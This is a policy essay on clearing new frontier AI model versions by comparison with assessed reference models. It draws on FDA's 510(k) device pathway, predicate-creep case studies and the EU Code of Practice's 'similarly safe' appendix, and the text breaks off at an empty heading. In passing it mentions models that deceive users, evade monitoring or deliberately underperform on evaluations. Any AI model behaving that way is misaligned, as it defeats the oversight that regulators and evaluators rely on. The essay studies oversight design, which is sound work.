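# Substantial equivalence as a template for clearing new versions of AI models

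## How can a product be cleared by comparison with an earlier one?

Under a legal test called substantial equivalence, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer sell a new medical device without proving its safety from scratch if the device is sufficiently like one already on the market. Most devices that need FDA review before sale reach the market this way. Regulators of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, would face a comparable stream of products, since developers release new versions every few months and some differ only modestly from the last. These regulators could adopt a similar rule, letting a developer release a new version after showing that it is close enough to one already assessed.

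### The device test

Congress created the test in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Before that, the states had supervised devices largely as they saw fit. Many people lost confidence in state supervision after users of the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive introduced in 1970, suffered serious infections and several died. The US Supreme Court recounted this history in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The Amendments sort devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II, and replacement heart valves in Class III, where most devices need premarket approval, the most demanding review.

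A new device starts by default in Class III, the strictest class. To move it out, the manufacturer has to show FDA that it is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed device that does not need premarket approval. Lawyers call the older device the predicate and the application a 510(k), after a section of the statute.

Under FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), reviewers first confirm that the predicate is lawfully on the market, then ask whether the two devices have the same intended use, meaning the same general purpose or function. The diseases and patients may differ within that purpose. For example, a metal plate for breaks in the middle of a long bone and a plate for breaks at its ends both fix long bones, so one of them can be the predicate for a plate that treats both kinds of break. By contrast, FDA found a new intended use and required premarket approval when the maker of a surgical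 device for destroying heart tissue wanted to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. That treatment requires extensive, maze-like lines of destroyed tissue, and the predicate's review had not covered whether they would cure the condition or what damage they might do.

Reviewers next compare the two devices' technology. If the materials, design, energy source and other features are the same, the new device is substantially equivalent. If they differ significantly, it is substantially equivalent only if the differences do not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness" and the evidence shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA defines a different question as one that the new technology raises, that did not apply to the predicate, and that poses a significant concern.

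Two of the agency's examples show how to apply the definition. In the first, a company replaces a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos with a laser. The purpose is unchanged, but the laser fails because reviewers now have to ask what heat does to an embryo, which they didn't need to ask about the mechanical tool. In the second, a company puts a new coating on a knee implant. Reviewers want to know whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays fixed in the bone. They would ask the same questions about the old coating, so the implant passes this step and the review moves on to the performance data.

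Reviewers decide whether a new device's technology raises different questions from the predicate's before they weigh performance data. They do so in this order because the predicate is what FDA calls a "proxy" for an independent finding of safety, and a proxy can only replace an inquiry that someone has already made. FDA reported in 2014 that only about a tenth of its refusals were due to a new intended use, and that it rarely refused a device because its technology raised different questions.

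FDA says that 510(k) applications typically need performance data, that the amount grows with the differences between the devices, and that very few applications rest on written description alone. Most of the data come from laboratory bench tests, and FDA's main device office asked for clinical data in fewer than 10 percent of applications. In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, the legal scholar Robert Kim (2026) describes the 510(k) route as having no testing requirements, clinical or otherwise, which overstates how little testing is required in practice.

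### Premarket approval

Premarket approval involves no predicate, so the manufacturer must give reasonable assurance, from evidence about the device itself, that it is safe and effective. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, an application includes laboratory studies of matters such as toxicity, wear and shelf life, and clinical investigations with their protocols, adverse reactions, device failures and patient complaints. The Court explained in *Riegel* that, after approval, a manufacturer may not change the design, labeling or manufacturing process in a way that would affect safety or effectiveness until FDA agrees, and that FDA judges such a change by largely the same criteria as the original application.

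The two routes differ greatly in volume, time and fees. MedTech Dive (2026), reporting an analysis by the investment bank BTIG, counted 1,669 clearances through 510(k) in the first half of 2026, against 23 original premarket approvals. Clearance took about 156 days on average and approval nearly 599, though a few outliers pushed the approval figure up from about 402 the year before. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists standard fees of $28,653 for a 510(k) and $636,732 for premarket approval in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Review hours differ even more than fees. The Court in *Riegel* put an average premarket approval at 1,200 hours of review, while Kim cites an average of 20 hours for a 510(k). Both figures are old, and the devices that go through premarket approval are generally riskier and newer, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the use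 of comparison. It still explains why manufacturers prefer the 510(k) route when they can use it.

### What a new version of an AI model is

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model predicts text and other data well. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using example answers, ratings and practice on tasks, so that the model follows instructions and declines some requests. The product users receive always includes more than the weights. The developer adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request, and safeguards, such as a separate program that screens for requests about weapons. It may also connect tools, such as web search or a place to run code.

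A model version is this whole package as the developer releases it. Any part can change without the others. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, whereas a new pretraining run takes months. A regulator that looked only at the weights would miss some important changes, because a developer can leave the weights untouched and still alter the model's affordances, meaning what the deployment lets it do, such as reach the internet, operate other software, or spend more computation on an answer.

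AI developers release new versions often. Anthropic released new Claude models in February, May, August, September, October and November of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Developers also change prompts and safeguards between named releases, often without announcing it.

A full assessment examines a version's risks and safeguards without relying on its similarity to another model, which makes it the counterpart of premarket approval. No single protocol exists, but the large developers do broadly similar things. They test capability, such as whether the model could carry out long tasks unsupervised, or help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also test propensity, meaning what the model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users or tries to get around monitoring when it has the chance. Specialists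 then attack the safeguards to see whether they hold, and outside evaluators may run their own tests.

A developer can run an automated set of questions overnight. But a trial that compares how people manage a laboratory task with and without the model's help needs recruits, supervisors and weeks of work, and someone then has to interpret the results. A thorough assessment therefore takes at least weeks and can take months. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. A developer that now releases a model every two or three months could not spend that long on each one in turn.

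### The proposal

Clearance by comparison would let a developer skip most of a full assessment for a version that has changed little. The developer would name a reference model, an earlier version that has been fully assessed. It would disclose what has changed since that version, test both versions on the properties relevant to the risks, and show that any differences fall within limits the regulator had set beforehand. It could then release the new version. The new version would need its own full assessment if the differences exceeded those limits or if the change raised a risk that the reference model's assessment had not examined. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already contains a similar route.

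The argument for release then rests on two claims: that the reference model was acceptable, and that the new version is no worse in any way that matters. Device law often provides weak support for the first claim. Congress let many devices already on sale in 1976 stay on the market and let new devices be cleared by matching them. As a result, the Court said in *Riegel*, devices on the 510(k) route have "never been formally reviewed" under the Amendments for safety or efficacy. An AI regulator could avoid this weakness by requiring a full assessment of the first reference model. The second claim is harder to establish, especially if each cleared version can serve as the reference for the next. With devices, this has led to predicate creep, a gradual departure from the original product.

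The main reason to want such a rule is what Kim calls the update problem. Developers revise software rapidly and in small steps, which makes a heavy review before each minor change a poor fit. Kim doubts that this justifies weaker review of medical AI, but the problem is real, and delay creates safety risks too. Suppose a developer discovers that a particular phrasing bypasses one of its model's safeguards and has a fix ready. The public would keep using the vulnerable version while the fixed one waited for a full round of tests. An AI regulator also couldn't simply copy the device timetable, because a 510(k) takes 156 days on average, longer than any gap between the Claude releases of 2025.

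The main worry is that a finding of equivalence is not a finding of safety. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court repeated its earlier description of the 510(k) process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". FDA would dispute so sharp a contrast, because it sees the comparison as relying on an earlier determination that the predicate, the older product, was reasonably safe and effective. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the comparison is only as reliable as that earlier determination. If assessors judged the reference model correctly, their judgment also holds for a new model that closely matches it, but if they overlooked a danger, the new model will be cleared with the same danger.

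### Where the analogy strains

Device law relies heavily on intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. FDA determines a device's intended use from the manufacturer's proposed labeling, which makes sense for a catheter. The closest device to a general-purpose model is probably the scalpel. FDA accepts "cutting tissue" as a complete statement of a scalpel's use, and calls such statements "tool type" indications. Removing a particular kind of cancerous cell is too specific to be a tool type indication. FDA has declined to set a fixed rule for when a specific use of a general tool becomes a new intended use, because it wants reviewers to weigh the public health considerations in each case.

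An AI developer could write a label as general as a scalpel's, such as "answering questions and carrying out tasks on a computer". Every later version would match it, so the intended-use step would exclude nothing. A narrow label would be no better, because a frontier model has thousands of specific uses and no developer would list the ones that worry regulators most, such as help with a weapon. Device law partly addresses this by letting FDA attach limitations to a clearance when an unlisted and harmful use is reasonably likely, but for a frontier model, misuse is close to being the main question.

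Even narrow medical AI has this problem. Kim's example is Brainomix software that flags brain scans so that doctors see suspected strokes sooner. FDA cleared it to prioritize scans, not to diagnose, but a model that can pick out strokes has in effect learned to diagnose them, and doctors who find its flags reliable may start to treat them as diagnoses. FDA appears to recognize the difficulty. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency has asked for comment on a "competency-based" approach to devices that use generative AI. For frontier models, the best substitute for intended use is probably a list of dangerous capabilities, propensities and deployment affordances, which a reviewer would check for changes from the earlier version.

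Design is another weakness in the analogy. An engineer can tell much about a catheter's safe uses from its diameter, number of channels and flow rate. Nobody can do this with a neural network, because training produces the weights and no one specifies what each of them is for. Kim compares such systems to drugs, whose side effects are discovered only in trials. Even two models with the same architecture and training data can learn different things. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers trained four networks that differed only in their random starting points. Some learned features appeared in all four, while others had no counterpart in the rest.

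FDA has applied the 510(k) test widely to medical AI, and Kim counts 1,195 devices cleared by substantial equivalence among the 1,247 on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices. In some cases the predicate contained no AI. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance, expressly permits this so long as the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Kim thinks this goes beyond what the statute allows. Whether or not Kim is right, the easiest path through the device test, where matching technology is enough by itself, has no safe counterpart for AI models. A developer would have to test how both versions behave, and the choice of tests would matter as much as the results. In a 2022 review that Kim cites, 70 of 86 AI systems for reading medical images performed worse on data from outside their training and validation sets, a few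 of them by more than 20 percent.

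## What happened when medical devices were cleared in long chains?

A device that FDA clears by comparison can become the predicate for another device, which can become the predicate for a third. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes how this leads to predicate creep. FDA clears a device whose materials, power source or target body part differ slightly from its predicate's, then clears another that differs slightly from that one. Eventually the newest device may bear no resemblance to the last device for which anyone supplied scientific evidence of safety.

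### The metal hip

The ASR hip, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, is a well-documented example. In a total hip replacement, a surgeon fixes a cup in the pelvis and attaches a ball to a stem in the thighbone. Most earlier implants paired metal with plastic, but the ASR's ball and cup were both cobalt-chrome alloy. The FDA reviewed the ASR in three steps, all through 510(k).

FDA cleared the original version in August 2005. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) describes a one-piece metal cup, balls 39 to 55 mm across, and a sleeve that joins the ball to the stem. The company cited three sets of predicates, each matching part of the design. One was its own Pinnacle metal liner, which, unlike the one-piece ASR cup, sits inside a separate shell. Another was a metal hip made by Wright Medical. The third was its own Ultima ball and sleeves. The Ultima ball was unipolar, a type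 surgeons normally use when they replace only the ball and leave the patient's own socket in place. The public summary contains no test results for the assembled hip, though the full application may have included some.

In January 2008 FDA cleared a second version. Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR 300 ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, a copy of the FDA file, shows that DePuy had added three spikes to the outside of the cup to help hold it in the bone and had made no other changes to the cup's design. The ASR XL followed six months later. It had cups of 64 to 70 mm, while the original range stopped at 62 mm, and balls of up to 63 mm. "A modification is simply being made to add additional cup sizes," DePuy wrote in the application, which Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* reproduces. The company listed seven predicates, including both earlier ASR cups. It supplied no clinical data for either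 2008 version and wrote that neither raised new issues of safety or effectiveness.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the predicates of DePuy's ASR XL hip implant back more than five decades, through 95 devices, including 52 cup components and 15 balls and sleeves. According to Lefkovich and Rothenberg, DePuy combined three characteristics from different predicates, and no one tested the combination in a clinical study before the implant went on sale.

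In September 2008, two months after the last clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were redoing ASR XL operations at a high rate. By 2010, the registry for England and Wales put the five-year rate at about 13 percent, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the product in Australia in 2009 and worldwide in 2010. By then, about 93,000 patients had received some form of ASR implant, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Rita Redberg, senior author of the ancestry study, said repeat operations could leave some patients needing walkers or wheelchairs.

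The ASR's design was probably already failing when FDA compared the spiked and larger versions with it. The ASR had been in use outside the US since 2003, and the five-year failure rate published in 2010 has to come from patients who had surgery by about 2005. The larger sizes that FDA cleared in July 2008 are therefore unlikely to explain that rate. Both of FDA's comparisons may have been accurate, but the new versions still had the same flaw.

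FDA later examined metal hip implants that surgeons had removed. It associated the release of metal with larger balls, wear at the joint between ball and stem, shallow cups, and loading on the cup's rim. The agency cautioned that the removed implants may not represent all patients, but most of these problems depend on how the parts work together. A reviewer would find that hard to judge by matching each part to a different predicate.

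The hip was also legally unusual. Congress intended Class III devices like it to go through premarket approval, but the law let such devices use 510(k) until FDA either moved them to a lower class or called for full applications. Ardaugh and colleagues counted 19 types of Class III device that could still use 510(k) at the end of 2012. FDA ended this option for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016. The ASR shows what can go wrong when a regulator uses comparison for a high-risk product, but it may be weaker evidence about the moderate-risk devices that account for most 510(k) clearances.

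### Mesh and surgical robots

Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, studied surgical mesh, a sheet that surgeons implant to support weak tissue, for example in a hernia repair. They used public summaries to find the predicates of all 77 meshes that FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, then the predicates of those predicates, and so on until the records ran out.

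The typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations. One mesh had 165. Of the 74 meshes whose predicates the researchers could identify, they traced 52 back to products on sale before 1976. They couldn't trace the others that far because paperwork was missing. The network had only six pre-1976 products at its root, and one of them, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants. The researchers found no public clinical data for any of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants.

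Three meshes in the network were later recalled for design or material flaws that caused serious and irreversible harm. Each had been on the market for three to five years before its recall, long enough for other meshes to descend from it. One had 24 descendants, and the other two had 13 and 10. Twelve of the 74 new meshes, or 16 percent, descended from at least one of the three. Manufacturers cited products that were on average about four and a half years old, so a flaw that took that long to surface could already be in the next generation.

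A mesh that descends from a flawed device did not necessarily inherit the flaw, since its maker may have replaced the faulty material. Zargar and Carr accept that inheritance is hard to quantify. The overall recall rate for mesh is not very unusual either. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026) found that 10.8 percent of mesh and similar tissue products had been recalled. This was more than double the rate for lasers and energy devices, but close to the 10.7 percent that an earlier study reported for orthopedic devices.

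Lefkovich and Rothenberg mapped the ancestry of a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si, and found a different pattern. The 50 devices in that ancestry fell under 15 of FDA's product codes, which group devices by use and technology. Separate branches of ordinary instruments for keyhole surgery, for cutting tissue and for freezing it converged on a computer-controlled system, and FDA had filed one ancestor under operating tables. A device can therefore become much more complex in a few steps if its maker merges several familiar products. Lefkovich and Rothenberg suggest treating a change of product code along a chain as a quick warning sign, because comparing the technology of every ancestor takes too long.

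### What recalls can show

Two studies in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2023 covered the pathway as a whole. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kushal Kadakia and colleagues examined 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I is FDA's most serious recall category, for products likely to cause grave harm or death. They could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 devices (44 percent) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall.

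That share is a poor measure of risk, because every device in the sample had been recalled. The team therefore also examined 265 newer devices that had used the recalled ones as predicates. Compared with matched controls, devices cleared through a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves (95 percent confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4). The study covered only one generation, and César Caraballo, one of the researchers, told Yale Daily News (2023) that he would like to see the "children of children" of recalled predicates examined too.

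In *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined which features of a 510(k) application are associated with later recalls. They used software to extract the predicates of 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of the devices (11.4 percent) had a Class I or Class II recall. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls in total had a recall probability 9.3 percentage points higher than devices whose predicates had none, but the first group made up less than 1 percent of all devices. Citing more predicates was also associated with a small increase in recall probability, of 1.25 percentage points for each standard deviation in the number cited.

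Recalls were slightly more common when a device's newest predicate was younger, which is perhaps not what a critic of old predicates would expect. Medical Xpress (2023) plausibly suggested that this is because people know less about the safety of products that are new to the market. According to McCarty (2023), in *JAMA article says three recalls for predicate devices drives recalls*, the team found no discernible association between recalls and technological differences from the predicate. This counts against a simple account of predicate creep in which bigger changes are more dangerous. But the researchers compared devices with their direct predicates and not with remote ancestors, so the finding doesn't show whether the risks of small changes add up.

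None of these studies can show that a predicate caused a recall. A manufacturer with poor quality control may make both the predicate and its successor, and some kinds of device are more hazardous than others. Matching removes only part of this problem. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) shows how misleading a raw comparison can be. Among 28,556 devices, those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of those cleared by 510(k), and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. This is presumably because FDA reserves premarket approval for the riskiest devices, not because clinical trials made them worse.

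Recalls are also a rough measure of harm. Companies recall products over packaging and sterilization as well as design, and they sometimes stop selling a flawed product without a recall. The ASR XL recall was only Class II, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011), so it would not have counted as serious under Kadakia and colleagues' definition.

*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (2023) examined devices that their makers modified after a full initial assessment, known as premarket approval. Each additional modification per year was associated with a 28 percent higher risk of recall. Troubled devices may need more fixes, which would explain some of this, but the finding suggests that a full initial assessment does not make later changes safe.

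### AI-enabled devices

Nearly all the AI-enabled devices on FDA's list were cleared through 510(k). Kim traces the predicates of one, WRDensity, which was cleared in 2020 and uses AI to interpret images of breast density. The chain includes products with and without AI and goes back to 1991, where FDA's records of it end. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger mapped the predicate chains of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. They reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023 that more than a third of the devices had a direct predicate without AI, and that the AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology.

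The pattern had barely changed by 2024. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), the 155 AI devices cleared by 510(k) that year relied on 141 different main predicates, 50 of which contained no AI. Only four of the 141 had entered the market through De Novo, the route in which FDA weighs the risks of a new kind of device that has no predicate. The other 137 had themselves been cleared by comparison with earlier devices. Predicates cited by more than one 2024 device were typically less than a year and a half old.

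*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined what developers change when they update these products. Of 416 devices, 101 had at least one update, but developers reported retraining the model on new data for only six. The most common change was a new task. FractureDetect, for example, first detected fractures in wrists, then in ankles, elbows and other parts of the body.

The same team trained models to spot collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from three US hospitals, then retrained each model on 5,000 images from one of the other hospitals. They scored accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Retraining raised the score at the new hospital by 0.075 on average, but lowered it at the original hospital by 0.176. A reviewer who saw results only from the new hospital would have called the update an improvement. These were research models, not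 cleared products, but the experiment shows why reviewers need to see the old tests repeated as well as the new ones.

Recalls of AI devices have been fairly uncommon so far. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, typically a little over a year after authorization. Only 13 of the 43 had reported a clinical performance study. The low total is weak evidence that the devices are safe. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that developers can fix software through updates that nobody labels a recall, and that many of the devices are too new to have a long record.

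### The verdict of 2011 and the replies

FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health, to review the 510(k) pathway. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the institute's committee concluded that 510(k) clearance is not a determination that a device is safe and effective, and could not become one while the legal standard remained equivalence to an earlier product. The committee advised FDA to design a replacement instead of repairing the process. David Challoner, who chaired the committee, later wrote that the original device in a chain "might never have been assessed for safety and effectiveness" (quoted in *The Rheumatologist*). The committee did not claim that devices on the market were generally unsafe, and FDA kept the pathway.

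FDA's main defense is that serious failures are rare. Herper (2023), in *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, reported that the agency answered the *JAMA* studies by citing fewer than 150 recalls in five years, against more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the pathway. The comparison is too generous because it sets five years of recalls against a number of devices that would take about 36 years to clear at the recent pace of about 3,300 a year. Comparing 30 recalls a year with 3,300 clearances gives a rate closer to one in a hundred, which is still low.

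Supporters also argue that comparison gets improvements to patients sooner. A manufacturer that can use 510(k) usually gets a decision months earlier than one that needs premarket approval. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked on the Everhart study, told Medical Xpress that the process "energizes innovation and competition", though she wanted more guidance on some kinds of application. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro 2014) defends the process as the right approach for most devices. Even Lefkovich and Rothenberg accept that laboratory testing usually controls the risk from small steps.

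Full review would not have caught everything either. Redberg told UCSF that premarket approval does not always involve randomized trials. Maryam Mooghali of Yale and colleagues studied high-risk devices and found no consistent link between the clinical evidence before approval and serious recalls afterward, RAPS reported.

The 2011 committee asked what a clearance proves, and FDA responded with the failure rate of cleared products. Most devices are simple enough to do well under either kind of review. A low average failure rate is much weaker evidence about the rare, severe failures that matter most with frontier AI.

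### Rules for choosing a predicate

FDA's 2014 guidance lets a manufacturer cite several predicates for a device that combines their features, as long as they all share the new device's intended use. It rules out taking the intended use from one product and the technology from another with a different use. DePuy's mixture of hip parts shows how much combining the guidance still allows.

In 2018 the agency's leaders said they intended to publish a list of devices whose predicates were more than ten years old. Everhart and colleagues' results suggest that age was the wrong target. FDA took a different approach in a draft guidance of September 2023, which advises manufacturers to prefer a predicate that:

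- FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods
- has performed as safely and as well as expected
- has no unresolved safety problems in its use or design
- has had no recall related to its design.

The draft also asks manufacturers to explain their choice in the public summary. These are recommendations, and as Ardaugh and colleagues explain, a manufacturer may legally cite even a voluntarily recalled device unless FDA has formally removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. Zargar and Carr make the simpler proposal that FDA publish each device's full ancestry so that anyone can check it for products that later proved faulty.

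### What the record predicts for AI models

Mesh makers cited predicates about four and a half years old, and even at that pace flaws spread to later devices before the recalls. If an AI developer releases a version every three months and a flaw takes a year to surface, about four later versions could already share it. A regulator would need a record of every version's ancestry to know which ones to re-examine.

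The hip and robot cases also suggest that reviewers will miss problems that arise from combining parts. A developer might use the weights of one assessed version with the tools of another and the safeguards of a third. Each part would have a valid predicate even though nobody had tested the three together.

The inference is weaker in other respects. Unlike many device chains, an AI chain could begin with a fully assessed product. A device maker may cite a competitor's product without having its test data, but an AI developer can usually run the same tests on its old and new versions in the same week. It can also withdraw a model it hosts within hours, whereas removing an artificial hip requires surgery. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, it can no longer withdraw the model.

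AI regulators would also start with poorer information about failures. Joint registries revealed the ASR's failures because they recorded which implant each patient had received and whether it needed replacing. Few users of an AI model know which version they used, and a developer can replace a faulty version without announcing it. Unless developers have to report incidents by version, a chain of AI clearances could look safer than a chain of device clearances only because nobody is counting the failures.

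## Does any AI rule already clear models by comparison?

The EU has the closest existing rule. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, whose misuse or failure could cause harm on a large scale, to assess and reduce this "systemic risk". In July 2025 the European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, in which independent experts describe one way to comply. Appendix 2 of its Safety and Security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lets a developer omit some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The drafters' public statement gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of the models the chapter covered at the time.

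### The work a developer would otherwise do

Before putting a model on the market, a developer that follows the Code identifies the model's systemic risks, analyzes each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The developer always includes four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful people.

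The analysis includes up-to-date tests of what the model can do and tends to do, scenarios of how harm could occur, and an estimate of how likely and severe that harm would be. Independent outside evaluators also test the model. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The developer then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

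### Choosing the reference model

A reference model must itself have completed this full process and been found to have acceptable risks, and the AI Office must have received its report. The requirements are looser for models that were already on the market when the Commission published the Code. The developer must also have a good understanding of the reference model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

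The Code presumes that developers know their own models well enough. A developer can use another company's model for comparison only if it has all the information needed to run the full process on that model, including the weights. This is much stricter than device law. Published weights alone would probably not be enough, because the process also uses information about how the model was trained.

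### Comparing the new version with it

The new version has to meet three conditions. One is that the developer must not foresee any materially different scenario in which the new version could cause the harm in question. For example, if the reference model could only answer questions and the new version can operate a web browser, the new version might carry out steps of a cyberattack that the reference model could only describe. This condition resembles FDA's rule that a device's technology must not raise different questions of safety.

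The new version's scores on light-weight benchmarks (quick standard tests) must also be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability if it does not materially increase the risk. The Code gives no figure for "negligible" or "minor", and it is doubtful that light-weight benchmarks can establish equivalence at all. The Code does require developers to draw out the model's full ability, so a model that deliberately underperforms should not be mistaken for a weaker one.

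The benchmark condition only makes sense for tests of dangerous capability, where a lower score is safer, and not for tests such as how often a model refuses to help with a weapon, where a lower score is worse. Changes in propensities and safeguards therefore fall mainly under the remaining condition. It requires that the developer know of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. The developer must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased. A developer that looks less carefully will know of fewer differences. This would be a serious loophole if the Code did not also require internal evaluations of the new version.

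Developers must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty when they judge the benchmark scores, the known differences and their own knowledge of the reference model. This seems to require a score that is clearly no higher than the reference model's, even though the margin of error in the benchmark condition lets a slightly higher score pass. A cautious developer would treat a close result as a failure, but the Code doesn't say so.

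Each comparison covers only two versions, so the same weights need one comparison with web access and another without it. Developers also make the comparison separately for each risk. If a new version counted as similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks, outside evaluators would still have to test its hacking ability.

The appendix doesn't require a developer to use the same reference model for every risk, so a developer could compare a new version with one older model for weapons and another for manipulation. The ASR hip, whose parts each matched a different predicate, shows the danger of this approach. The Code reduces the danger by still requiring the developer to evaluate the new version as a whole.

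Few flagship releases could meet the conditions for every risk. Developers usually release a new flagship because it is better at tasks such as programming and science, and those skills also help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The rule better suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, or the same model with a repaired safeguard, so it does little for the releases that take longest to assess.

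### What the status removes

A developer whose new version qualifies can omit up to five duties:

| Duty | When the developer can omit it |
|---|---|
| Testing by independent outside evaluators before release | For each risk on which the version qualifies |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | For each risk on which the version qualifies |
| An updated Model Report every six months, required for a developer's most capable models | If the version qualifies on every identified risk |
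| A published summary of the Model Report | If the version qualifies; the Code does not specify whether this means on one risk or all of them |
| A published summary of the developer's general safety framework | If all of the developer's models qualify |

The developer still has to run its own evaluations, model and estimate the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, maintain safeguards, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It also has to send the AI Office a Model Report explaining how the reference model and the new version each meet their conditions. The comparison therefore removes much less work than a 510(k) does in device law, where it replaces premarket approval altogether.

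This might save a developer a few weeks. The Code's example of a proper search for outside evaluators is a public call lasting 20 business days, and the evaluators' tests would typically take at least 20 more. But a developer could search before the model is finished and have the outside tests run alongside its own. If a proper search finds nobody qualified, the developer can proceed without outside evaluators, though it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision.

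The loss of outside scrutiny probably matters more than the time saved. Outside evaluators are the people most likely to notice when a developer wrongly judges a version to be equivalent, and the status removes their guaranteed access both before and after release. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on these evaluators' qualifications and independence, so the Office evidently considers their role important.

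Under the Code, the developer makes the comparison itself and no regulator has to agree before release, whereas FDA must find a device substantially equivalent before its maker can sell it. The developer's Model Report is normally due by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report has to explain why the risks are acceptable, but it can leave out the detailed justification for the comparison. The AI Office might therefore first see that justification three weeks after the public starts using the model.

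The Code does improve on device law in recording failures. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within ten. Each report must identify the model. If developers name the exact version, the AI Office could trace a fault to other versions that relied on that version.

The same chapter contains a second, cruder comparison. A developer doesn't have to follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little. Nobody has to have found the downloadable model safe, so the exemption will cover more models as downloadable ones improve.

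### Can one comparison rest on another?

Suppose a developer puts version A through the full process, including tests by outside evaluators, then releases version B without outside evaluators on the grounds that it is similarly safe to A. The Code is unclear on whether the developer can release version C by comparing it with B.

The argument that B can serve as a reference model starts from the rule that every model, including a similarly safe one, must complete the full process before release. The Code requires outside evaluators "unless" the model is similarly safe, so the exemption from outside testing is part of that process. B has therefore completed the process. Its developer has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its report. On this reading, B qualifies as a reference model for C, C can then qualify as one for D, and a chain can form.

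The argument against relies on the last paragraph of Appendix 2, which covers what happens if A loses its status as a safe reference. One option is for the developer to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for B, which implies that B hasn't completed that process. On this reading, only A can be the reference model, and the developer must compare C with A, just as it did B. A would then be a fixed anchor, whereas the first reading allows rolling comparison.

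The stricter reading is more convincing. Under the Code, developers are to interpret its terms in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and a long series of versions that no outsider had to test would serve that aim badly. But the text supports the looser reading well enough that a developer could adopt it in good faith. The AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on the point, but it could settle the matter through the Signatory Taskforce, a group of companies that have signed the Code. The AI Office chairs the group, which exists to help signatories apply the Code consistently, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

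Even on the looser reading, a chain of models would be safer than a chain of devices. For each of the four listed risks, a developer must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and check every new version against them. If a series of small gains took a model past one of those levels, the developer's own evaluations should reveal it. But an outside evaluator might not have checked those evaluations since version A.

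### When a reference model loses its status

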